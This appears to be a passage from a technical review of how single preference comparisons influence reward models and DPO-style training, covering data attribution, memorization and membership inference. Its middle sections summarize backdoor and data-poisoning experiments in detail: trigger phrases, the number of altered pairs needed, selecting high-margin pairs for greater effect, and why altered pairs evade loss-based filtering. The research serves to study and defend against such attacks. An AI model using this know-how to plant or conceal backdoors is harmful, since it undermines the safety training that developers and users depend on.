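Very strong preferences create a different problem. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyzed how a change in one preference probability alters the others in a Bradley-Terry model. Take three answers, A, B and C. Let $p$ be the probability that A beats C, and $q$ the probability that C beats B. Because reward differences add up, these two numbers determine the probability that A beats B, and its rate of change with $p$ is

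$$\frac{\partial p_{AB}}{\partial p} = \frac{q(1-q)}{(p + q - 2pq - 1)^2}$$

This rate exceeds 1 only when $p$ and $q$ lean in opposite directions, and it becomes very large when they are near opposite extremes. At $p = 0.99$ and $q = 0.02$ it is about 22. Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which $q = 0.02$ and two training runs on the same data produce values of 0.9801 and 0.9999 for $p$. The first model gives A a 50% chance of beating B, and the second gives it 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for the second, but its own formula yields 99.5%.)

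This small change in $p$ raises the reward difference between A and C from 3.9 to 9.2. A single label can have a similar but smaller effect. Suppose 98 of 100 labelers prefer A to C, $q$ is 0.02, and nobody has compared A with B. The model gives A a 50% chance of beating B. Deleting one of the two dissenting votes raises this chance to 67%, while deleting one of the 98 majority votes instead lowers it only to 49.7%.

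Reward models and DPO both have this weakness because both use the Bradley-Terry formula, and a small $\beta$ magnifies it in the policy. It also limits the case for easy pairs, because a dataset of one-sided comparisons shows clearly which answers are better but gives poor information about how much better they are. That may be enough for ranking answers, but the best policy under RLHF or DPO also depends on the size of the reward differences.

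### Checking the scores against retraining

The most direct check on an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the change. This takes a lot of compute even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on GPT-2 Small in which researchers removed 50 of 1,024 training sequences one at a time. They repeated the process with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences, which took 2,550 training runs. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that removing one example at a time can also miss effects that appear only when a group of examples is removed together.

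Min and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju all judged that retraining with each comparison left out in turn would take too much compute, so they checked their scores in other ways, such as detecting flipped labels, training on large groups of pairs or inspecting examples. The scores have been useful for sorting comparisons, but their accuracy for a single comparison is still unknown, both for reward models and for DPO.

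Removing groups of examples has had mixed results. During DPO training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find the preference pairs responsible. Filtering out those pairs and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

Similar attempts with SFT mostly failed. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used several attribution methods to choose 10% of an OLMo model's SFT data for removal. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing data at random. After the removal, the model told users "Your feelings are valid" just as often, although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant combination of words. Training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, could reproduce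 most of the model's general assistant-like behaviours. Evidently, a model can learn the same behaviour from many parts of a dataset, so it can still learn it after one part is removed. The DPO and SFT projects also differed in their models, data and target behaviours, so they don't show that DPO is more sensitive to its data.

Such redundancy makes it hard to infer a single example's effect from a group's, or the reverse. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers often look for an influential group by collecting the examples with the largest individual scores, which relies on the effects adding up. They don't add up even in the ten-vote example, where eight votes oppose two. Deleting one of the two dissenting votes raises the reward difference by 0.69, so deleting both would raise it by 1.39 if the effects added up. But deleting both leaves a unanimous vote, for which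 no finite reward difference is best.

A group's average effect can also hide opposite effects within the group. Of the 100 worst-scoring pairs in HH, 38 had correct labels, so deleting all 100 could improve a reward model even if deleting only some of those 38 would harm it. The effect of a single pair may also be too small to observe. Zhang and colleagues gained 8.7 percentage points on the Llama model by leaving out thousands of pairs, an average of less than 0.01 points per pair.

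## Corruption experiments: how many altered labels it takes to change the model

The effect of one comparison is usually too small to observe, so researchers alter many at once and count how many it takes to change the model's behaviour. Most of these experiments come from security researchers, who want to know how much of the training data an attacker would need to control. The counts also measure influence, because if one method needs fewer altered comparisons than another to reach the same change, each one had more influence on average.

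Most of the experiments plant a backdoor. The researchers add a fixed word or phrase, the trigger, to some prompts and flip the labels on those pairs, so that the data favour the harmful answer whenever the trigger is present. Then they compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. A small number of altered pairs has a clear effect in this design because no unaltered pair contains the trigger, so nothing in the data directly opposes them. Correct labels on similar prompts counteract an ordinary labelling mistake, so backdoor experiments probably overstate the influence of such mistakes.

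### The reward model changes before the policy does

Much of the later work builds on Rando and Tramèr's experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They altered 0.5% to 10% of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out pairs with the trigger added, and counted how often the less harmful answer scored higher. Averaged over the two model sizes, altering 0.5% of the pairs cut this accuracy from 75% to 44%. The table gives the figures for the smaller model.

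| Share altered | Pairs altered | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, most harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | – |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 26.9% |

If the trigger made a reward model reverse every judgement, its accuracy would fall from 73% to about 27%. The first 212 altered pairs therefore caused about two-thirds of the largest possible drop, and the next 1,900 caused nearly all the rest. Without the trigger, accuracy did not fall at any number of altered pairs tested.

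The last column shows the results of altering the pairs that a reward model trained on clean data judged to have the largest gap in harmfulness. Rando and Tramèr conclude that this works about as well as choosing pairs at random. It did worse at 0.5% and nine points better at 3%. The 13-billion-parameter model fell to 29.5% at 3% with randomly chosen pairs, so the 38.2% may be from an unusual run.

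The policy was much harder to change. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs were altered, for both model sizes. At 4%, the reward model already ranked answers almost as wrongly as at 5%, so its ranking can't have been the main obstacle. But its confidence in the wrong ranking kept growing as more pairs were altered. PPO also can't reinforce a harmful answer unless the policy writes one.

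In this experiment, the altered pairs also influenced the policy through their prompts. The PPO stage reused the prompts from the comparisons, so altering 5% of the pairs also put the trigger in 5% of the PPO prompts. If a developer used separate prompts for PPO, the policy might never encounter the trigger in training, even if the trigger badly distorted the reward model's scores. The effect of altering 5% of the pairs therefore reflects the combined influence of the labels and the prompts.

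Rando and Tramèr's measure of success probably made the policy look more robust. For each of 224 test prompts, they generated an answer by greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step. If the probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.1% to 40% while that of a refusal stayed at 60%, this procedure would still produce the refusal.

### The same comparisons under DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO on the same harmlessness comparisons. They altered either random pairs or the pairs with the largest margins under a policy trained on clean data. The table gives their results after five epochs. The GPT-4 scores are harmfulness ratings from 1 to 5. The other rows give the increase in the answers' harmfulness when the trigger was present, measured by a clean reward model.

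| Model and measure | Random 0.5% | Random 1% | Random 4% | Random 5% | Selected 0.5% | Selected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rating | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| Llama 2 7B, reward model | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 | 2.46 | 2.95 |
| Mistral 7B, reward model | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 | 1.62 | 4.57 |
| Gemma 7B, reward model | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 | 2.49 | 5.00 |

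By GPT-4's ratings, altering 212 selected pairs had the same effect on Llama 2 as altering 1,700 random ones, eight times as many. The match between the ratings, 3.42 and 3.43, is partly luck. The ratings are noisy, because GPT-4 rated the model with 5% of pairs altered half a point less harmful than the one with 4%. By the reward model's measure, altering 1% of pairs by selection matched altering 4% at random for Llama 2, and roughly did so for Gemma. For Mistral, altering 1% by selection had a larger effect than altering 5% at random. Altering one selected pair therefore had the same effect as altering between four and eight random ones.

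When pairs were chosen at random, about 4% to 5% had to be altered to change the model, much the same as under PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the two algorithms directly, with 10% of pairs altered at random, $\beta = 0.1$ and a similar amount of training, and found similar results. But 10% is well above the share needed to change the model under either algorithm, so a difference in sensitivity would be easier to see at 2% or 3%.

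It is not obvious why the margin should predict influence. For log-linear DPO, Yang and colleagues showed that the push from a flip depends only on how the two answers' features differ, and the margin doesn't enter into it. But the margin itself contains that feature difference. With $\Delta\psi$ for the difference, the margin under the clean policy is

$$m = \beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^{\top}\Delta\psi$$

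Here $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the change in parameters from clean training. A flip pushes the parameters in proportion to $-\beta\,\Delta\psi$, and the component of $-\beta\,\Delta\psi$ that points opposite to this change is $m / \lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert$. Ranking pairs by margin therefore ranks them by how strongly their flips would undo what the model learned. With a trigger, the flips should undo it only when the trigger is present, but the same pairs are still the natural candidates.

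The same derivation works for a linear reward model, with the reward difference in place of the margin, so it doesn't explain why selection would help against DPO and fail against a reward model. Perhaps the PPO stage evens out the differences between pairs. The discrepancy may also come from the measurements. Reward-model accuracy depends on how many test pairs change order, including those where the two answers are nearly equal, and it can't fall much below 27%. Harm ratings reflect how bad the answers are. A few extreme pairs could easily affect harm ratings more than accuracy.

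Another reason for caution about the contrast between the algorithms is that the results come from separate papers with different code and different amounts of training. Rando and Tramèr also used the altered data in the SFT stage, which could have made the policy more willing to write the harmful answers that were then rewarded during PPO. They say the attack also works with clean SFT data and that they included the altered data only for simplicity. They tested selection at several doses only on the reward model, so a fair test of selection against a PPO policy is still missing.

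The safest reading is that DPO is no more sensitive than PPO to a typical altered pair. But under DPO, influence is concentrated in certain pairs, and developers can identify them using a cleanly trained model. This may be mildly reassuring to developers worried about honest mistakes, because people tend to disagree about close calls, where the margins are small, and flipping those pairs should do the least damage.

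Which pairs are influential depends on the model. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, far above the 0.5% expected by chance, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The selection study by Zhang and colleagues also found that the favoured pairs differed between models.

Two attempts to improve on selecting pairs by margin failed. Choosing pairs by how well their gradients aligned with the average gradient beat random choice but did worse than the margin. Using this alignment to thin out a larger set of high-margin pairs weakened the effect at low doses, from 1.62 to 0.55 for Mistral at 0.5%. This may be because the average gradient is close to zero near the end of training, so its direction is mostly noise. Spreading the selected pairs over different kinds of harm didn't help either.

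At a dose of 0.1% (about 43 pairs), the trigger had little effect in either Llama 2 or Mistral, and selection had no clear advantage. The figures are averages over hundreds of pairs that all push the model in the same direction, so even these experiments do not measure the influence of a single pair.

### Beta, epochs and the trigger

In the exact solutions, a small $\beta$ increases the effect of a flipped label at the optimum but can reduce it in a short training run. Pathmanathan and colleagues varied $\beta$ for Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of pairs altered and found that the backdoor grew stronger as $\beta$ fell. They attribute this to a low $\beta$ letting the model move further from its starting point.

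The optimizer, RMSprop, may partly explain this, because it largely cancels the factor $\beta$ that weakens flips in short runs. The result might differ with plain gradient descent. A lower $\beta$ also lets the unaltered pairs move the policy further, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the altered pairs gained influence relative to the rest.

More epochs also strengthened the backdoor, except when too few pairs were altered at random. With Llama 2 and 4% of pairs altered at random, the reward-model measure rose from 0.41 after two epochs to 3.02 after five. With 0.5% selected, it rose from 0.78 to 2.46. With 0.5% chosen at random, it went from −0.20 to 0.08, which is still no effect. Under PPO, Rando and Tramèr found that a second epoch made the backdoor work with 3% of pairs altered, though less well than one epoch with 5%. Two passes over 3% expose the policy to the trigger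 more often than one pass over 5%, so the number of exposures doesn't fully determine how strong the backdoor is.

Changing the model takes far more altered labels without a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels in Mistral's training data without changing the prompts, they needed to flip about 25% of the pairs, more than 10,000, even when they chose which pairs to flip. This had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, which leaves no information in the labels about which answer is safer.

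The ten votes in the first section suggest why the results differ. Without a trigger, many correct pairs about similar requests counteract each flipped pair, so the flipped pairs change the model only if they outnumber or outweigh the correct ones. When a trigger is used, it appears only in the altered pairs, which all favor the same behavior, so a few hundred are enough.

Altered pairs are also hard to find, because a model that has learned the backdoor predicts their labels well. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss from a dataset with 5% altered, most of the altered pairs stayed in. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the selected altered pairs, but few of those chosen at random.

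### Several direct losses on the same altered data

Comparisons between algorithms are fairer when all of them are trained on the same corrupted file. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this for five losses that train the policy directly, using Llama-2-7B and HH comparisons with a trigger. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by answer length and has no reference policy. SLiC-HF stops widening the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers once it reaches a set size, and adds an SFT term. The table compares each corrupted model with one trained on clean data. It shows how far a reward model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell when the trigger was present, and how far they moved in either direction when it was absent.

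| Loss | Fall with trigger | Change without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |
| Robust DPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |

Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient and suggest that its resistance to overfitting is part of the reason. This explanation fits IPO's finite target. In the last column, however, IPO's behaviour *without* the trigger changed almost twice as much as DPO's, and for helpfulness alone it changed by 21 points. The altered pairs may have had as much influence under IPO as under DPO, but with less of that influence tied to the trigger.

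Robust DPO barely differed from DPO, probably because its correction assumes random flips and every flipped pair here contained the trigger. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip varied from pair to pair, DPO and SimPO were the most sensitive to flips, and robust DPO was somewhat less sensitive.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of loss. In a similar test on UltraFeedback that used DPO for every model, the average fall ranged from 13 points for OLMo-1B to 33 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. It is therefore risky to compare doses of altered labels between algorithms that were tested on different models.

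Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers that users have marked as good or bad, rather than from pairs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary users could change a model just by writing prompts and rating the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from a simulated attacker who rewarded false statements about an invented animal. Under KTO, the share of false answers to multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%.

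They then repeated the test with DPO and describe the effect as comparable, but their numbers don't support this very well. They report a rate of 11% for DPO "relative to model prior", which could mean an 11% rate or a rise of 11 points. Either is far below the KTO result. When they asked open questions instead, the DPO model gave the false answer 5% of the time, and the KTO models mostly reverted to their original answers. The experiment shows that models trained with either loss can learn false claims from ratings, but it isn't good evidence that the effect is equally strong for both.

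### When an added pair does more than the one before

Fu and colleagues also measured how the effect grows with the dose. In this test they edited the chosen answers in HH to mention a particular company or political subject, added a trigger to the prompts, and left the rejected answers alone. They varied the altered share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target. For the small model Phi-2 and the company Tesla, the fit was

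$$\log f = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the altered share.

On this curve, each extra percentage point of altered data multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. Going from no altered data to 1% adds 0.11 percentage points to the frequency, and going from 2% to 3% adds 0.75. The same number of altered pairs therefore has more than six times the effect when 2% of the data is already altered. An exponential curve is nearly flat at the low end, which suggests the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a tiny amount of altered data can change behaviour dramatically.

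The curve can't keep rising for long, since a frequency can't exceed 100%. The line fitted to Llama-3-8B's mentions of Trump passes 100% at a dose of 3%, and it fits worse than most of the others. A curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off would probably describe the data better.

Reward models responded quite differently in the experiment by Rando and Tramèr, where the first 212 pairs caused most of the drop in accuracy. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. A reward model's accuracy changes as soon as one score passes another, which takes only a small shift when the scores are close. A language model that almost never mentions Tesla must become many times more likely to do so before anyone notices. Altered pairs can therefore change a model's scores a lot before its behaviour visibly changes, so the average influence per pair is a poor guide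 to what one more pair would do.

### Edited answers and flipped labels in SFT

SFT looks by far the most sensitive method when the answers themselves are altered. Fu and colleagues moved their edited answers from the DPO stage to the SFT stage and measured how much more often the model mentioned the target when the trigger was present. The table gives the average over four targets.

| Model | Edited answers in SFT | Edited answers in DPO |
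|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 86% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 97% | 82% |

The losses may explain this. SFT raises the probability of every token in the edited answer, including "Tesla". DPO only has to make the edited answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the two differ in many ways besides the name. If the edited answer was already better written or more polite, the policy can lower its loss by learning those qualities instead, and the pair's weight in the gradient then shrinks before the policy has learned to mention Tesla.

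Rando and Tramèr trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SFT alone on their flipped-label data, at the 5% and 10% doses that had worked with PPO, but the backdoor did not generalize to new prompts and topics. In SFT, a flip only swaps one target answer for the other, which changes little when both are short or evasive, as HH answers often are. A reward model can still learn from the contrast between the two answers.

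Which methods are most vulnerable depends on what the experimenter changes. SFT is the most vulnerable to a false sentence inside a chosen answer. Methods that use both answers appear more vulnerable to a wrong preference between two ordinary answers, but the evidence for this comes from one experiment on one dataset.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The difference between the number of altered examples and their share of the data matters greatly for large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which matters more for backdoors in SFT. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models for each setting. The backdoor's success depended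 mainly on the number of altered examples and changed little as clean data increased. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern. In pretraining, 250 altered documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not.

A simplified model shows why the share of altered examples might not matter. Suppose the trigger has its own weight in the network. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they have no gradient on that weight, and it moves only in steps that include an altered example. Adding 99,000 clean examples lengthens the training run without changing those steps. For flips without a trigger, the effect depends on the share. If 10% of the votes on otherwise identical comparisons are wrong, the best margin is $\log 9$, about 2.2, whether there are a thousand votes or a hundred thousand.

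For each altered example, Souly and colleagues included one clean example in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Only the ordinary harmless instructions grew a hundredfold, so the ratio of altered examples to the most relevant clean examples was always one to one. This limits the result, and adding 100,000 such refusals would be a harder test.

Hillel and colleagues found similar evidence for preference data when they used KTO to teach a model false financial news, with UltraFeedback examples as the clean data. The model gave the false answer 34% of the time before any altered data, and 73% after training on 100 altered examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones. They suggest that the altered examples all push in one direction, and that unrelated examples don't cancel this push because their gradients are mostly at right angles to it.

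Rando and Tramèr, however, concluded that the share of altered examples matters more than the number of altered prompts the policy encounters. They kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and the share rose together, and their conclusion rests on a single comparison between two epochs at 3% and one epoch at 5%. Their clean data also consisted entirely of harmlessness comparisons, which directly discourage harmful answers. The results are consistent with each other if the effect depends on the number of altered examples relative to the number of clean examples that concern the same behaviour. No experiment on preference data seems to have varied those two quantities separately.

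The number of training steps may matter as well as the number of examples. In pretraining experiments with a Pythia model, Souly and colleagues found that when each batch contained more altered examples, it took more of them in total to change the model. They suspect that the model must be trained on altered data for a certain number of successive steps. If so, an example's influence depends partly on which other examples share its batch.

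### Whether the change survives later training

Later training stages can undo almost all of an SFT example's effect, even if it was large at first. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) varied the share of altered examples in SFT and in the DPO stage that followed. With 2% of the SFT examples altered, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean comparisons, the trigger no longer visibly changed a reward model's scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, at any of the SFT shares tested.

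Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), models did steadily worse at mathematics as the share of SFT examples with faulty reasoning grew, for all six kinds of error tested. GRPO training then brought them almost to the level of models that had started from clean examples, whatever the share of faulty ones. Later training is less likely to remove a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't lower the model's reward until someone uses the trigger, whereas faulty mathematical reasoning lowers it whenever it leads to a wrong answer.

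Results on backdoors conflict. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived both SFT and DPO, and another in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, and they describe the evidence as inconclusive. In their own pretraining runs, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how the altered examples had been spread through the earlier data, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start.

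## Memorization and membership tests: which algorithm leaves traces of single examples

A single pair can change the probability of its own answers even if it has no measurable effect on general behavior. Two kinds of test look for this change. Tests of counterfactual memorization check whether a model reproduces a training example that it would not have produced without training on it. Membership inference tests check whether an observer can tell that an example was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it. If training made the five career suggestions ten times as likely, their probability would still be only about $10^{-25}$, so the model would never recite them, but an observer who could read its probabilities might notice the change.

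### What a code-completion model reproduces

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, followed training examples through each stage of RLHF at Google DeepMind. Their main model, Gemini Nano-1, has 1.8 billion parameters and fills in missing code using the text before and after it. They had the larger Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs as test data, using an invented cryptography library so that no model could have been pretrained on the programs.

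In 3,562 of the programs, the missing text was a random line, always labeled "good". The other 2,992 programs open a file. In about half of these, the researchers replaced the file path with an invented, personal-looking one containing a name such as MeganCollins, and labeled it "good". The rest kept their original paths, which were labeled "bad". There were 100 invented paths, so each appeared in about 15 programs.

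The researchers count an example as memorized if the model completes the prompt with the missing text and a control model, trained on the same data minus that example, does not. A completion counts as a match if its edit distance from the missing text, divided by the length of the longer of the two, is at most 0.1. The researchers generated completions by taking the model's most likely token at each step, and they excluded examples whose missing text was very short or closely resembled something in the prompt.

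Training a separate control for every example would have taken too much compute, so they used one fixed control that had seen none of the 6,554 programs. This makes the test looser than the definition, because a true control would have trained on the other 6,553 programs, which use the same library and often perform the same tasks, and might have predicted some of the missing lines. The rates in the table therefore probably reflect, in part, what the models learned from similar programs.

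| Use of the examples | Model | Full examples memorized | Planted paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reinforcement learning stage of the RLHF run used the prompts from these programs but not the missing text, so that text could influence the policy only through the reward model's scores. The reward model had learned from the examples, since it scored the good paths well above the bad ones. But a single score for a whole completion carries little information about its exact wording. Memorization of reward-model data was also rare when Pappu and colleagues used larger models and Anthropic's HH comparisons.

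The SFT memorization rates come from unusually aggressive training. The learning rate was more than a thousand times the one used for reinforcement learning, and the model made 18 passes through the data. It then solved 6.7% of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with 18.3% for the control. Gentler SFT would probably lead to less memorization, but that seems unlikely to close the gap between 50% and 0%.

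### Why IPO gave two different results

IPO, the DPO variant with a finite target margin, memorized full examples about as often as SFT did but reproduced almost none of the planted paths. The difference may come from the way the researchers built the preference pairs. IPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, but the full examples had only good labels, and the good and bad paths belonged to different programs. The paper's appendix on IPO does not explain how the researchers handled this, so any account of the difference is partly guesswork.

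For another dataset, they made bad examples by taking code from a different program. If they did the same here, each full-example pair matched the right line with an unrelated one. The rejected lines would have had little in common with each other, so the most consistent effect of training would have been to raise the probability of the right line, as in SFT.

For the planted paths, the natural rejected answer is the program's original path. The policy could then reach IPO's target margin by learning to prefer personal-looking paths in general, without learning which path belonged to which program. At that margin, the pair would no longer produce a gradient. A policy that picked one of the 100 planted paths at random would be right 1% of the time, which is close to the observed 0.6%. Under SFT, random guessing among the 100 paths still leaves a loss of $\log 100$, or 4.6, on each path, and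 the model can lower it only by learning the individual matches.

Another weakness of the comparison between IPO and RLHF is that the models differed as well as the algorithms. The control for IPO was the original pretrained Gemma, which had not received the code-completion training that the Gemini control had. If that control missed lines that a trained one would have guessed, the test overstated IPO's memorization. Pappu and colleagues also did not test DPO. Their results are good evidence that a reward model passes on very little exact text, but weaker evidence about how much more a direct method memorizes.

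### SFT memorization after reinforcement learning

In most pipelines, the chosen answers or similar text also appear in an SFT stage, and reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what the model memorized there. Pappu and colleagues found 319 full example programs that their model had memorized in SFT, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward model that had never seen them. Between 43% and 47% of the 319 remained memorized, slightly less than the "majority" reported in the paper's abstract.

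The strength of the KL penalty hardly affected that share, but it made a large difference to the planted paths.

| KL coefficient | Planted paths reproduced | Score on single-line completion |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.507 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 |
| 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 |

A strong penalty thus preserves what the SFT model memorized. With the weakest penalty, the policy lost most of the paths, but its score on an ordinary completion test also fell by more than half, so the paths may have disappeared as part of a general decline.

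Reinforcement learning may also preserve earlier memorization for a reason unrelated to the explicit penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model that learns from its own samples tends to reach a solution close to where it started, while SFT can move it much further. The paper measured the loss of earlier knowledge and abilities, not of memorized text, so the connection to memorization is plausible but untested.

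A model that no longer reproduces an example may still retain it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained three models with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions that contained no personal data. Before and after training, they asked the models for 200 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company email. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of them before training and 74 after. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, which suggests that they were recalling real addresses rather than guessing more freely. The figure of 74 comes from the best checkpoint, so it probably overstates the typical increase. Even so, some of the SFT examples that seemed to vanish in the DeepMind study could reappear after further training.

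### Detecting that a pair was in the data

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested membership inference on preference data at Amazon. Their attack compares the trained policy with a reference model, usually the SFT model from which preference training started. For a whole pair, the score is

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

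and a high score suggests that the pair was in the training data. In the career example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 3, so the score is $e^{2} - e^{-3}$, or 7.3.

They trained Mistral-7B on answers from Stack Exchange, where users' votes determine which answer is preferred. The table gives the attack's AUC for telling training examples from unseen ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

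| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −1.95 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.77 |
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | −1.04 |

PPO earned a higher reward than DPO, so its low AUC doesn't mean that training had little effect. Together, the comparisons evidently changed the policy's behavior, but they left no detectable trace of the individual answers they contained.

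The settings favor this result to some extent, because DPO's learning rate was about nine times PPO's and six times SFT's. DPO might have left weaker traces at a lower rate. The strength of traces can also vary widely between SFT runs. Here, SFT trained directly on the chosen answers, but the attack barely detected them. In DeepMind's aggressive SFT run, the model memorized many of its examples word for word.

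How well membership tests work also depends on the task. On Stack Exchange, the AUC for whole pairs under DPO was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B. On film reviews, where the preferred answer is the more positive one, it was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2, 0.56 for Mistral-7B and 0.50 for OpenLLaMA-7B. Feng and colleagues attribute the lower values to the easier task. Mistral-7B could tell the better review from the worse one more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. By then DPO barely trains on pairs the model already ranks correctly with ease, and if the model separates unseen pairs just as well, little distinguishes the unseen pairs from the training pairs.

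The attack can also miss a preference that the model has learned. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, where both career answers lose another 20 in log-probability, the margin stays the same but the attack's score drops from 7.3 to about 0.00000002, because both ratios are close to zero. An attack that used the difference in log-ratios would still detect the preference, so an AUC near 0.5 does not prove that DPO left no trace.

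### The theoretical case against DPO

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO should leak more than PPO. They start with upper bounds on how far each policy's true reward can fall below the best possible. Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the error in the learned rewards, $\varepsilon_x$ the error from a finite sample of prompts, and $\varepsilon_y$ the error from a finite sample of answers.

| Data | Limit for DPO | Limit for PPO |
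|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | $2\varepsilon_r$ | $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_y$ |
| New data | $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x + 2\varepsilon_y$ | $2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_x$ |

(The paper's statement has $\varepsilon_x$ in the top right cell, but its proof gives $\varepsilon_y$.) DPO's limit is lower on the training pairs and higher on new data, so the paper concludes that DPO overfits more. But these are only upper limits, and a method with a higher limit doesn't necessarily do worse.

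They then prove that a DPO model reveals membership at least as strongly as a PPO model. The proof assumes that there is no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), that both methods reach their global optimum, and that the observer can apply the same loss threshold to every example. The first assumption is hard to take literally, because DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio and would then be zero for every answer.

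The conclusion also seems to conflict with the exact solutions, in which DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if their models are flexible enough. At that optimum, both methods must reveal membership equally. The proof reaches a different result because it restricts DPO to the two answers in each pair but lets PPO choose among all possible answers. The measured gap more likely comes from how training approaches the optimum, since DPO trains on the exact text of the pairs and PPO trains on answers the policy writes.

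A further theorem, which covers any algorithm that overfits, gives a lower bound on a score that the logistic function converts into a probability of membership. Both terms of the bound are zero or negative, so the guaranteed probability never exceeds 50%, which is what an observer would assume before seeing the model. This guarantee is weak, and the experiments are much better evidence than the theory.

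Differential privacy is a defense that caps how much any single example can change the distribution of models that training might produce. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applied the Amazon attack to DPO models, with 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 unseen ones. Differentially private fine-tuning did not reduce the attack's success enough, so the cap can evidently be too loose to hide which pairs were used in training. Replacing the real pairs with synthetic ones generated with differential privacy brought the attack's success close to chance.

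### Traces from newer reinforcement learning

Much recent reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which come from checking a final answer in mathematics or code. This training needs no human comparisons, so membership tests on it are relevant only to the policy stage of RLHF. The tests suggest that the usual membership attacks can miss traces of training examples left by that stage.

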